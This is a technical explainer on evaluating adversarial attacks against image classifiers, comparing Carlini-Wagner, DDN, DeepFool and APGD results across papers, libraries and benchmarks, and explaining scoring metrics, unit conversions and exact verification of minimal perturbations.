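Without retuning, the older Carlini-Wagner attack would probably have done much worse on MNIST, because 100 steps at its usual learning rate of 0.01 hardly change blank pixels. The best learning rates on MNIST were 0.1 for a search of 100 steps and 0.5 for a search of 25. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are completely black, 0.01 was still best for both search lengths. An experimenter who had only cut the number of steps would have blamed the attack for poor results caused by an unsuitable learning rate.

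How an attack divides its budget also affects its results. One search of 100 steps and four searches of 25 take the same amount of computation, but the single search gave a mean distortion 8% lower. It also failed on six of the 1,000 images, because one value of $c$ does not work for every image.

The DeepFool row may be unreliable. Rony and colleagues used the version in Foolbox, a public library of attacks, and it failed on a quarter of the digits. Carlini and Wagner reported no failures for their own version on the same architecture. The trained weights could explain the difference, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the code or its settings.

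### What a common limit on queries measures

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) applied one limit to a much larger group of attacks. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and the attacks' original developers, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They did not test any MNIST networks.

Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image, with each forward pass and each backward pass counting as one query. An attack that made one of each per step therefore got 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues enforced the limit without editing the attacks' code by wrapping the network in a program that counted the passes. Once an attack reached 2,000, the program returned correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could keep running but found nothing new.

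The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example from the whole run, because some programs return only the image from their last step, which may be worse than an earlier one. Fixed-budget attacks get an extra search for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which they succeed, and the queries used in this search count towards the 2,000.

Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how far it lowers robust accuracy across all distances. They take the closest adversarial example that any attack found for each image, and treat this collection as the result of one ideal attack. The score, which they call optimality, is

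$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and $\epsilon_0$ is the distance at which the ideal attack has fooled the network on every image. $A$ is the area under the robust accuracy curve for the tested attack between 0 and $\epsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the same area for the ideal attack. For example, if a network has 90% accuracy and an $\epsilon_0$ of 2, then $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is 1.8. If $A^*$ is 0.8 and $A$ is 0.9, the attack scores $(1.8 - 0.9)/(1.8 - 0.8)$, or 90%. An attack that never succeeds scores zero.

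The overall score is the average over several networks. DDN came first for L2 on CIFAR-10, with 92.9%. The ideal attack is just the best of the attempts, so a score of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the pool had found a closer adversarial example. The team had a stake in the ranking because its members had helped to develop DDN, several other leading attacks and AdvLib, one of the libraries. They released their code and let others submit results, so outsiders can check the scores.

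Without a shared limit on computation, an attack can win simply by running longer, and readers learn little about its method. The limit also suits people who have to attack thousands of images or generate adversarial examples throughout training.

The 2,000-query limit, though, severely shortens the Carlini-Wagner attack. The long MNIST run above used about 54,000 gradients, or about 108,000 queries if each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Splitting 2,000 queries across nine values of $c$ would leave about 111 steps for each, far fewer than the 1,000 that Adam can need to get close to its final result. Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack to fit the limit but otherwise kept its default settings, whereas Rony and colleagues had retuned it.

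The AttackBench scores therefore measure efficiency. Someone measuring a classifier's robustness needs the smallest distortion, and an attacker who has the weights can run an attack overnight. The MNIST results show that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget, so a comparison should include one run with the same budget for every attack and another long enough for each attack to stop improving.

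### The same attack in different libraries

The most striking difference in AttackBench is between two versions of one attack. APGD is a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. Under L1 distance on CIFAR-10, its original code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. (Cinà and colleagues attribute the higher score to AdvLib in their 2025 summary, but the results for individual networks match the original code.)

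Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points at each distortion limit, while the original starts from one. The extra starts use up queries that the attack needs to try smaller limits. Without a cap on queries, the same setting might do no harm or even help, so the 26% reflects a poor match between the default and the test as much as a fault in ART.

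Original code is not always the safer choice. On ImageNet under L2, the original APGD scored 36.2% and AdvLib's version scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib's version used the difference of logits ratio.

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack also varies widely. The table gives its optimality on the five CIFAR-10 networks, with a plain average in the last column and DDN for comparison.

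| Version | No defence | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with data augmentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 44.0% | 95.2% | 61.2% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| ART | 84.8% | 46.6% | 88.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
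| TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 60.3% | 44.8% | 69.3% | 84.4% | 64.8% |
| DDN, in Foolbox | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |

On the undefended network, the best Carlini-Wagner version scores 2 points below DDN and the worst, from TorchAttacks, scores 33 points below it. A researcher would therefore report a large advance over Carlini-Wagner with TorchAttacks as the baseline, but a small one with AdvLib, Foolbox or CleverHans. No library is best on every network, since TorchAttacks has the highest Carlini-Wagner score on the one with a certified defence.

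The query counts explain part of the spread. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version stopped after about 400 of its 2,000 queries. ART used nearly all of them but made about three backward passes for every forward pass, so it took fewer steps than AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues point out that some versions compute the gradients of the two competing logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough. None of the five versions is Carlini's own program, so the scores do not show how his program would perform under the limit.

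Differences in running time can be even larger. On the network with obfuscated gradients, ART's L-infinity version of the attack took 1,894 seconds and scored 57.9%, while AdvLib's took 37 seconds and scored 81.4%.

Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, including a version of DeepFool that crashes on certain labels. In their own tables, they list the TorchAttacks version of APGD on the undefended network with one forward pass, no backward passes and a success rate of 5.2%, yet give it an L2 score of 66.2%. An attack that computes no gradients should score close to zero, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

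### Faulty comparisons in DEEPSEC

Errors in attack code can spoil a whole study. Ling and colleagues (2019) reimplemented many attacks and defences in a single platform, DEEPSEC, to compare them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of the attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each. The Carlini-Wagner attack was not among the four.

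| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Carlini's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, MNIST, budget 0.3 | 30.4% | 66%, with his own code on the same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, with the CleverHans version |
| Iterated gradient sign, budget 0.3 | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier work |
| Projected gradient descent, budget 0.3 | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier work |

The fast gradient sign result is the clearest evidence of an error, because Carlini attacked DEEPSEC's own model. Earlier results on other networks are weaker evidence. Still, 75.6% is suspiciously low for an iterated attack with such a large budget.

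Ling and colleagues also gave no error bars. When Carlini ran their fast gradient sign code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, a difference between two single runs is statistically significant only if it is at least about 19 points. The standard form of this attack has no random step, so repeated runs on the same network and images should give identical results, and variation this large is a reason to inspect the code.

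Other mistakes were in the design. DEEPSEC compared two attacks that aim for the class the network considers least likely, one single-step and one iterative, but calculated their success rates over different sets of images. Against a network with adversarial training, the iterative attack succeeded on 163 of 1,000 images, or 16.3%. The single-step attack succeeded on about 52, but its rate was 39% because it covered only the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended network.

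Carlini also noticed that attacks in the MNIST results succeeded less often with an L-infinity budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which is another warning sign. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good attack should never do worse with it. A single-step attack that always uses the full budget can overshoot, so the experimenter should also try smaller steps. A budget of 0.6 is meaningless in any case, because changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image solid grey.

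The defence results had a more basic problem, because Ling and colleagues generated adversarial examples on undefended networks and replayed them on the defended ones, although they described the test as white-box. They then averaged the results over attacks and distances, but a defence is only as good as its result against the strongest attack. Carlini concluded that the main tables were useful only as a study of whether adversarial examples transfer between networks.

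He advised anyone who rewrites an attack to compare it with existing code, and pointed to correct versions in CleverHans. Later AttackBench scores suggest that one comparison may not be enough. Under the 2,000-query limit, CleverHans's Carlini-Wagner attack scored from 44% to 95.5%, depending on the network.

### Checking a baseline before trusting it

Running the attack on the reference classifier is a quick test, because others have published results for it. On the first 1,000 images, a long Carlini-Wagner L2 run should give a mean L2 distance of about 1.36 to 1.40, either untargeted or for the easiest target. Retraining the classifier can shift this slightly. Rony and colleagues got a mean of 1.6 or 1.7 with only 100 gradients, so a result that high suggests that the run was too short or the settings were wrong.

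Plotting the logit gap and the distance at every step, for a few images and several values of $c$, helps to find the cause. When the attack is working properly, the gap closes, the distance term pulls the image back towards the original, and the image then moves back and forth across the boundary, as Zhang and colleagues describe. If the distance is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If the gap doesn't change even with a large $c$, the gradients may be vanishing or the pixel range may be wrong. If the gap keeps jumping around, the learning rate is probably too high.

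The next check is to double the number of steps until the mean distortion stops falling. Bernhard and colleagues chose their 500 steps this way. If the learning rate is fixed at a high value, the distortion may level off early even though a lower rate would reduce it further, so it is worth repeating the longest run with a lower rate. More searches for $c$ should make little difference by then. If they still lower the distortion, the original number of searches was too small.

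The experimenter should run a second implementation of the attack on the same weights and images, with the same rule for success. Comparing the results image by image reveals more than comparing averages, since a bug may affect only certain digits or only images with many blank pixels. The experimenter should also count the queries each version makes, because two versions with the same settings can make different numbers of queries.

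A different attack can expose weaknesses that two versions of the same attack share. For each MNIST image, Rony and colleagues took the closest adversarial example found by the long Carlini-Wagner run, DeepFool or 1,000 steps of DDN. The mean distance fell from 1.396 for Carlini-Wagner alone to 1.378, so the Carlini-Wagner run had missed closer examples for some digits even with 54,000 gradients.

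## Scoring attacks and comparing numbers from different papers

An attack on 1,000 images produces 1,000 results, each either a distance or a failure. Authors summarise these results in one or two numbers, and the numbers they choose can determine which attack looks better. When the numbers come from different papers, the networks, images and units may also differ.

### How the scores are related

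Authors mostly use four scores: the mean distortion over successful attacks, the median distortion with failures counted as very large distortions, the success rate at a fixed $\epsilon$, and the curve of robust accuracy against $\epsilon$. The curve contains most of the information in the other three.

Let $d(x)$ be the distance from image $x$ to the closest adversarial example that the attack found. It is zero if the network already misclassifies the image, and infinite if the attack fails. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ as the share of the $N$ images whose distance is larger than $\epsilon$:

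$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : d(x) > \epsilon\}$$

If five images have distances of 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5, the network's accuracy is 80% on the unaltered images, 60% at an $\epsilon$ of 1 and 20% at an $\epsilon$ of 2. The attack's success rate is 100% minus the accuracy, so it is 40% at an $\epsilon$ of 1 and 80% at an $\epsilon$ of 2. The median distance, 1.2, is the $\epsilon$ at which accuracy drops below 50%.

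The mean distance is the area under the curve. Each image adds a strip of height $1/N$ that runs from zero to $d(x)$, so

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x d(x)$$

For the five images, both sides equal 6/5, or 1.2.

This relation no longer gives a finite mean if the attack fails on even one image. If the attack never fools the network on the fifth image, the curve stays at 20% however large $\epsilon$ becomes, and the area under it is infinite. To report a finite mean, the experimenter has to leave out the failure or invent a distance for it.

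### The mean over successes

Carlini and Wagner leave failures out, and so do Rony and colleagues when they report means. If an attack succeeds on $N_{\text{suc}}$ images, the score is

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{N_{\text{suc}}}\sum_{\text{successes}} d(x)$$

The targeted MNIST results from Rony and colleagues show how misleading this can be. The researchers attacked each of the first 1,000 test images nine times, once for each wrong class. The table gives the results over all 9,000 attacks and for the hardest target class for each image.

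| Attack and budget | All targets: success | All targets: mean L2 | Hardest class: success | Hardest class: mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 86.9% | 2.094 | 31.7% | 2.606 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 96.1% | 2.825 | 69.9% | 5.009 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.948 | 100% | 2.537 |
| DDN, 100 | 100% | 1.976 | 100% | 2.601 |
| DDN, 300 | 100% | 1.958 | 100% | 2.550 |
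| DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 1.951 | 100% | 2.535 |

For the hardest class, the single Carlini-Wagner search of 100 steps succeeded on only 31.7% of the images, while DDN with 100 steps succeeded on all of them. Their means are almost equal, at 2.61 for Carlini-Wagner and 2.60 for DDN, but the Carlini-Wagner mean presumably covers the easier images. DDN's mean on those images may be well below 2.60.

The low success rate is partly due to how Rony and colleagues define the hardest class. They take the worst result over the nine targets, so an image counts as a failure if the attack misses even one. The figures are consistent with this explanation, since about 1,180 of the 9,000 attacks failed, spread over 683 images, an average of fewer than two failures for each of those images. An attack that usually reaches its target can therefore still fail on most images under this definition.

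The two short Carlini-Wagner runs are just as hard to compare. The run with four searches succeeded on more than twice as many images as the run with one, but its mean was almost twice as high. Some of the increase may come from the harder images it added and some from its shorter searches, but the mean does not separate the two effects.

An attack can improve and still get a worse mean. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) ran DDN for 20 and for 100 steps on two copies of a small MNIST network, which differs from the reference classifier. They trained one copy normally and the other on adversarial examples from a gradient sign attack.

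| Training and DDN budget | Success at any distance | Mean L2 over successes | Success within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 20 steps | 82% | 1.40 | 70% |
| Normal, 100 steps | 100% | 1.41 | 87% |
| Adversarial, 20 steps | 51% | 1.28 | 44% |
| Adversarial, 100 steps | 100% | 1.60 | 72% |

On the normally trained network, increasing DDN's steps from 20 to 100 let it succeed on every image but slightly raised the mean perturbation size. With 20 steps, the adversarially trained network had the lower mean, which makes it look easier to fool, although DDN fooled it on far fewer images. With 100 steps, DDN succeeded on every image for both networks, and the adversarially trained network had the higher mean, as expected.

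Carlini and Wagner's own results include a similarly misleading comparison. In another version of their paper, on a smaller MNIST network, the fast gradient sign method has a mean L-infinity distortion of 0.12, lower than the 0.14 of their own attack. But it reached only 62% of its targets, while their attack reached all of them.

The mean distance over successful attempts is safe to compare between two attacks when both succeed on every image. Otherwise, the experimenter can average over the images on which both succeeded and report the failures separately. This requires the distance for each image, which published tables rarely include.

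### The median with failures counted as worst

In Rony and colleagues' medians, a failure counts as the distance to a uniform grey image. With mid-grey and pixels between 0 and 1, no pixel changes by more than 0.5, so on MNIST this distance is at most

$$\sqrt{784 \times 0.5^2} = 14$$

It is close to 14 for most digits, because most of their pixels are either blank or full ink.

In the untargeted MNIST test, DeepFool succeeded on 75.4% of images. Its mean perturbation size was 1.97 over those successes, and its median was 2.29 over all images. The median ranks failures above every success, so they fill the top quarter of the sorted list and the median falls about two thirds of the way up the successes. An attack therefore cannot lower its median by failing on difficult images.

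The distance assigned to failed attacks doesn't affect the median as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail, so 14 and 1,000 give the same result. Once more than half fail, the median depends entirely on the assigned distance. For the hardest class, the single Carlini-Wagner search of 100 steps would have a median close to 14, which reflects the penalty for failing and not the distances of the successful attacks.

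The median also ignores how bad the worst half of the results are. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues found the following for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Success | Mean L2 over successes | Median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 |
| DDN, 300 steps | 100% | 0.375 | 0.321 |

DeepFool's median is 17% lower than DDN's, but its mean is slightly higher because it did much worse on some images. Someone measuring a network's robustness on every image therefore has more reason to choose DDN, though DeepFool might be preferable for finding a single adversarial example quickly.

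### The success rate at a fixed epsilon

A success rate means little without a limit on distance. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method fooled the MNIST network on 99% of images, but its mean L2 distortion was 5.80 and it almost never succeeded within a distance of 2. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advises either reporting distortion when an attack has no limit, or setting a limit, stating it, and counting any adversarial example beyond it as a failure.

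With a limit, failures no longer cause trouble, because a failed attack and a success beyond the limit count the same. The score then depends on where the experimenter sets the limit. Rony and colleagues give the accuracy of their undefended MNIST classifier when each attack may use an L2 distance of up to 1.5:

| Attack | Mean L2 | Robust accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.396 | 42.1% |
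| DDN, 1,000 | 1.424 | 45.2% |
| DeepFool, 100 | 1.969 | 81.8% |
| Closest example from any of the three | 1.378 | 40.8% |

The mean distances for Carlini-Wagner and DDN differ by only 0.028, but the accuracies at a limit of 1.5 differ by 3.1 percentage points. Many images have their closest adversarial example at a distance near 1.5, so a small difference in distance moves several of them across the limit. For the combined attacks, accuracy falls from 40.8% at 1.5 to 9.2% at 2.0. At a much larger limit, both attacks would fool the network on every image, and the difference in accuracy would disappear.

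The last row combines the attacks correctly, by taking the closest example that any of them found for each image before computing the accuracy. This method requires results for each image. Taking the lowest of the three separate accuracies would give 42.1%, which is too high because it ignores the images for which only DDN or DeepFool found an example within 1.5. Published averages show only that the combined accuracy is no higher than the lowest separate one.

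Authors also calculate success rates over different sets of images. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy over all images is then the ordinary accuracy multiplied by 1 minus their success rate. For a network with 99% accuracy, a success rate of 91% gives a robust accuracy of 0.99 × 0.09, or about 8.9%.

The full curve of accuracy against the distance limit avoids choosing a single limit and includes failures without assigning them a distance. It still depends on the attack, because a better search can only lower it. The curve also does not show which images an attack failed on, so two attacks with identical curves may have succeeded on different images.

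### Rankings that change with epsilon

Comparing two networks at a single limit can also give the wrong impression of which is more robust. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published complete curves for 30 networks with defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They measured each network on 1,000 images under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity distance.

Scionis and colleagues also recomputed the rankings produced by AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at ten values of $\epsilon$. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack at one standard $\epsilon$ for each distance. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across those ten values. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

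These counts compare each network's highest and lowest rank over the whole range of $\epsilon$, so they do not mean that 17 defences change places near the standard $\epsilon$. Some of the changes in rank probably come from the extremes of the range. The ranking mostly follows ordinary accuracy when $\epsilon$ is tiny, and when $\epsilon$ is very large, several networks have accuracy close to zero and a handful of images can separate them.

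A more important reversal occurs between two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together and the other against L-infinity perturbations alone. At the standard L2 limit of 0.5, the first network had 58.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and the second had 71.1%. At larger distances the first network is more accurate, so the better choice depends on how large a perturbation the user expects.

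Scionis and colleagues propose a score that covers the whole curve, the Defense Optimality Index. They imagine an ideal network that, on each image, is as robust as the best of the tested networks. A defence's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal network's curve:

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{area under the network's curve}}{\text{area under the ideal curve}}$$

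The first network in the pair scores slightly higher on this index, 60.4% against 59.5%, despite being 12 points behind at the standard limit. The area under a curve is the mean distance, so the index is a network's mean distance divided by the ideal network's. Very large distances on a few images can therefore make up for small distances on many. Scionis and colleagues recommend also looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use, because the area does not show at which distances the network is robust.

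The accuracy curves of two networks do not always cross. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues compared a network they had trained on DDN examples with the one from Madry and colleagues' public contest. The DDN-trained network was more accurate at every L2 limit, but its lead grew from 20 points at a limit of 1.5 to 36 points at 2.0. Testing at a single limit would have ranked the networks correctly but given a poor idea of how much they differed.

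### Converting units

Comparing distances from two papers requires converting them to the same scale. The table starts from Carlini and Wagner's best-case L2 result on MNIST, which is 1.36 when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Convention | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1, or from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Pixels from −1 to 1 | 2 | 2.72 |
| Pixels from 0 to 255 | 255 | 347 |
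| Root mean square over 784 pixels, scale 0 to 1 | 1/28 | 0.049 |
| Root mean square over 784 pixels, scale 0 to 255 | 255/28 | 12.4 |
| Pixels divided by their standard deviation | about 3.2 | 4.4 |

A paper's wording may not make clear which convention it uses. Carlini and Wagner call L2 "the standard Euclidean (root-mean-square) distance", but Euclidean distance and root-mean-square distance are different quantities. Their figures must be Euclidean distances, because they write that changing one pixel from fully off to fully on gives an L2 change of 1.0. The root-mean-square change over an MNIST image would be only 1/28, or 0.036.

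Some scores cannot be converted into one another once they have been averaged over images. If two images have distances of 1 and 3, the mean distance is 2, but the mean squared distance is 5, and its square root is about 2.24. A reader who has only the mean squared distance cannot recover the mean distance. DeepFool's original score has the same problem because it divides each distance by the image's L2 norm before averaging.

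L-infinity distances scale in the same way as L2 distances, so 0.13 is about 33 grey levels out of 255. L0 distances do not depend on the pixel range, but on colour images they depend on whether pixels or colour values are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. Counting each changed colour value separately could give a number up to three times as large for the same image.

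Using the correct units does not make results from different datasets comparable. For a random target, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on MNIST and 410 on ImageNet. The ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels, so the attack changed about 2% of an MNIST image and less than 0.5% of an ImageNet one. The ImageNet network is therefore more robust than the MNIST network if one counts the pixels changed, but less robust if one takes the fraction. Carlini and Wagner warn that results for different models are not directly comparable.

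### The same attack in two papers

Two papers can report different distortions for the same attack even when they use the same dataset, architecture, distance and unit. In the original paper, the Carlini-Wagner attack has an average-case L2 distortion of 1.76 on MNIST. Rony and colleagues trained their own copy of the classifier, ran the attack on it and got 1.948, 11% more.

The gap matters to anyone who wants to know whether DDN is better than Carlini-Wagner. DDN's result can be set beside either figure:

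| Target class | DDN, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner result | Source of the Carlini-Wagner result | DDN's distortion, relative to Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 1.951 | 1.948 | Rony and colleagues | 0.2% higher |
| Average case | 1.951 | 1.76 | Carlini and Wagner | 11% higher |
| Hardest class | 2.535 | 2.537 | Rony and colleagues | 0.1% lower |
| Hardest class | 2.535 | 2.60 | Carlini and Wagner | 2.5% lower |

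On the same network, the two attacks are practically tied in both cases. Taking the Carlini-Wagner figures from the original paper makes DDN look clearly worse for an average target and slightly better for the hardest one. Almost all of the apparent difference comes from the set-up. In the average case, the ratio between the papers splits into two factors:

$$\frac{1.951}{1.76} = \frac{1.951}{1.948} \times \frac{1.948}{1.76} \approx 1.002 \times 1.107$$

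The factor of 1.002 compares the attacks, and the factor of 1.107 compares the two papers' versions of the same attack.

Rony and colleagues trained new weights, rewrote the attack for different software and let each search stop early. They also averaged over all nine targets, whereas Carlini and Wagner picked one at random. The random choice cannot explain much of the 0.19 gap between the two papers' averages. Carlini and Wagner report a standard deviation of 1.30 for random targets on their smaller MNIST network, and even with a spread that wide, the standard error over 1,000 images would be about 0.04. The published averages are not enough to tell how much of the rest comes from the weights and how much from the attack's settings.

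No single correction, such as dividing by 1.107, makes all of Rony and colleagues' results comparable with the original ones. Their Carlini-Wagner figure is 11% above the original for the average case and 2% below it for the hardest class. Their untargeted figure is 3% above the original best case. Retraining and changes of protocol can change the figures for easy and hard targets by different amounts.

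### Copied figures and other hazards

Rony and colleagues avoided this problem on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running both attacks themselves. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, they state that they copied the results of the long Carlini-Wagner run from the original paper. They probably did so because of the running time. Their untargeted run on 1,000 ImageNet images took 127,756 seconds. The targeted test used 100 classes per image, so at the same speed it would have taken about 148 days on one graphics card.

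The copied figures give Carlini-Wagner a mean of 0.96 over all tested targets and 2.22 for the hardest. DDN with 1,000 steps has 0.84 and 1.22. A lead of 45% for the hardest class is much larger than the differences between the two MNIST papers, so DDN may well be better. But the untargeted ImageNet results give reason to doubt the size of the lead:

| Source | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
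| Carlini and Wagner | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Rony and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Carlini and Wagner attacked the Inception v3 network on 1,000 images that it classified correctly and found their attack almost three times as good as DeepFool. Rony and colleagues also attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 correctly classified images, but found DeepFool better. The two groups used different versions of DeepFool and may have used different images and trained weights. Since the ranking of these two attacks reversed between the papers, an ImageNet figure copied from another paper is a weak basis for ranking a third attack.

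Rounding can cause an even larger difference on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues tested this with boundary projection, their attack that moves along the boundary between classes. With 100 gradients, its mean distortion was 1.43 when they rounded the pixels only at the end, and 0.28 when the attack rounded at every step and adjusted its steps to allow for this. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors add up over the roughly 268,000 values in an Inception image. Comparing one attack's distortion before rounding with another's after rounding could therefore be badly unfair, even if the attacks are equally good.

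Some figures reported for the same attack come from a different experiment. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (Čermák and Adam, 2021) reports a mean distance on MNIST of 7.85 for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and 10.07 for the targeted one, compared with 1.36 and 1.76 in the original paper. Čermák and Adam used a different network and 90 digits from a generative model. They kept only digits that the network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.99, which may have removed the ones easiest to attack.

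Their results on an adversarially trained network suggest that the scale differs too. The untargeted attack has a mean distance of 17.36 on that network. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, turning any image solid mid-grey changes it by a Euclidean distance of at most 14. A network gives the grey image only one label, so that change alone would fool it on about nine digits in ten. Either the reported distances are not Euclidean distances on this scale, or the attack did worse than turning every image grey. The figures still allow a comparison between attacks within that paper, but they don't belong in a table of results for the reference classifier.

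### Two sets of figures in the original paper

Copying results from the original paper is also risky, because its comparison of loss functions and its main evaluation give different MNIST results for what appears to be the same L2 attack.

| | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of losses | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Main evaluation | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| Ratio | 1.43 | 1.97 | 2.32 |
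| Main evaluation, squared | 1.85 | 3.10 | 6.76 |

The three ratios range from 1.43 to 2.32, so a different pixel scale, which would multiply all three results by the same number, does not explain them. Squaring the distances fits much better. The attack minimises squared distance, so Carlini and Wagner may have averaged the squared distances in the comparison of losses without taking the square root. This is an inference, and it conflicts with their statement that all their figures use the ordinary distances.

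The fit is not exact. The mean of squared distances is never smaller than the square of the mean distance, and it is larger whenever the distances vary. The best and average cases follow this rule, since 1.94 is above 1.85 and 3.47 is above 3.10. In the worst case, 6.03 is below 6.76, which is impossible if both figures describe the same distances. The two sets of results come from different images, which may explain this, and different settings or trained weights could also contribute.

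The main evaluation is the safer source because later results on the same architecture are close to it. An author who instead copied 3.47 as the average-case baseline could run DDN, get 1.951, and report a 44% reduction, even though the results of DDN and the Carlini and Wagner attack differ by only 0.2% on the same network.

### Checking a table that copies earlier numbers

1. Find out which results the authors measured and which they copied. If the caption does not say, look for a change in precision. In Rony and colleagues' ImageNet results, the copied means have two decimal places or fewer, and most of the others have four.
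2. Go back to the paper that the copied number came from, and make sure that it describes the experiment the table claims. Look for a second, conflicting figure in the same paper.
3. Convert every distance to the same unit. On the scale from 0 to 1, be suspicious of an untargeted MNIST L2 mean above 14.
4. Check that both attacks had the same goal: any wrong class, the easiest target, a random target or the hardest.
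5. Read the success rate beside each mean. If either is below 100%, ignore the means unless they cover the same images.
6. Compare the test images and the treatment of those that the network already misclassified.
7. Find out whether both attacks ran on the same trained weights. The same architecture is not enough.
8. Compare the number of steps, the confidence constant and the point at which each author rounded the pixels.
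9. Look for an attack that both papers tested. The difference between its two scores gives a rough idea of how much the set-up alone can change a result. Do not trust a lead smaller than that.
10. If the table ranks defences, check whether the attacks were designed for each defence. As Carlini points out, 90% accuracy under standard attacks does not beat 10% under attacks adapted to the defence.
11. If the table uses one $\epsilon$, look for the full curves and see whether they cross.
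12. If the conclusion depends on a copied number, run the older attack again on the new network. Rony and colleagues' long untargeted Carlini-Wagner run on 1,000 MNIST images took about 14 minutes, so on this benchmark there is little reason to copy the result.

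## Checking an attack against the smallest possible perturbation

Running several attacks on the same images shows which one finds the closest adversarial example, but there may be a closer one that they all missed. On a small network, researchers can check for one with a verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists.

### How a verifier finds the minimum

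A ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. For any one combination of these states, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels, and finding the closest adversarial example is easy. Finding the closest one overall is hard because the search has to cover every combination.

Suppose an image has a single pixel with a value of 0.5, and the logit gap that an attack has to close is

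$$g(x) = 0.8 - x - 8\max(0.45 - x,\; 0)$$

The ReLU in this formula is off when $x$ is at least 0.45, and the gap is then $0.8 - x$, which reaches zero at 0.8, a distance of 0.3 from the original. When $x$ is below 0.45, the ReLU is on and the gap is $7x - 2.8$, which reaches zero at 0.4, so the true minimum distance is 0.1.

A gradient attack would probably miss the smallest perturbation. The ReLU is off when the pixel is at 0.5, so the gradient shows only that brightening the pixel closes the gap. The attack would therefore brighten the pixel to 0.8 and return a distance three times the minimum.

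A verifier can narrow down the smallest possible perturbation by bisection, starting from the distance of the adversarial example that the attack found. It first checks half that distance, 0.15, which lets a pixel with value 0.5 range from 0.35 to 0.65, and finds an adversarial example. At 0.075 it proves that there is none. At 0.1125 it finds one again, so the minimum lies between 0.075 and 0.1125, and each further check halves the range. Carlini and colleagues used this procedure with a verifier called Reluplex and stopped once the range was narrower than 0.001. They started from Carlini-Wagner examples because starting closer to the minimum reduces the number of slow checks.

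The verifier also needs the distance limit as a constraint. Under L-infinity, this takes two linear inequalities per pixel. L1 distance requires absolute values, which Carlini and colleagues built from ReLUs:

$$|u| = \max(2u,\; 0) - u$$

This adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. A similar formula, $\max(u,v) = \max(u-v,\,0) + v$, covers max pooling.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a different encoding. A mixed integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$, they add a variable $a$ that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. If $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

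$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq u\,a, \qquad y \leq z - l(1-a)$$

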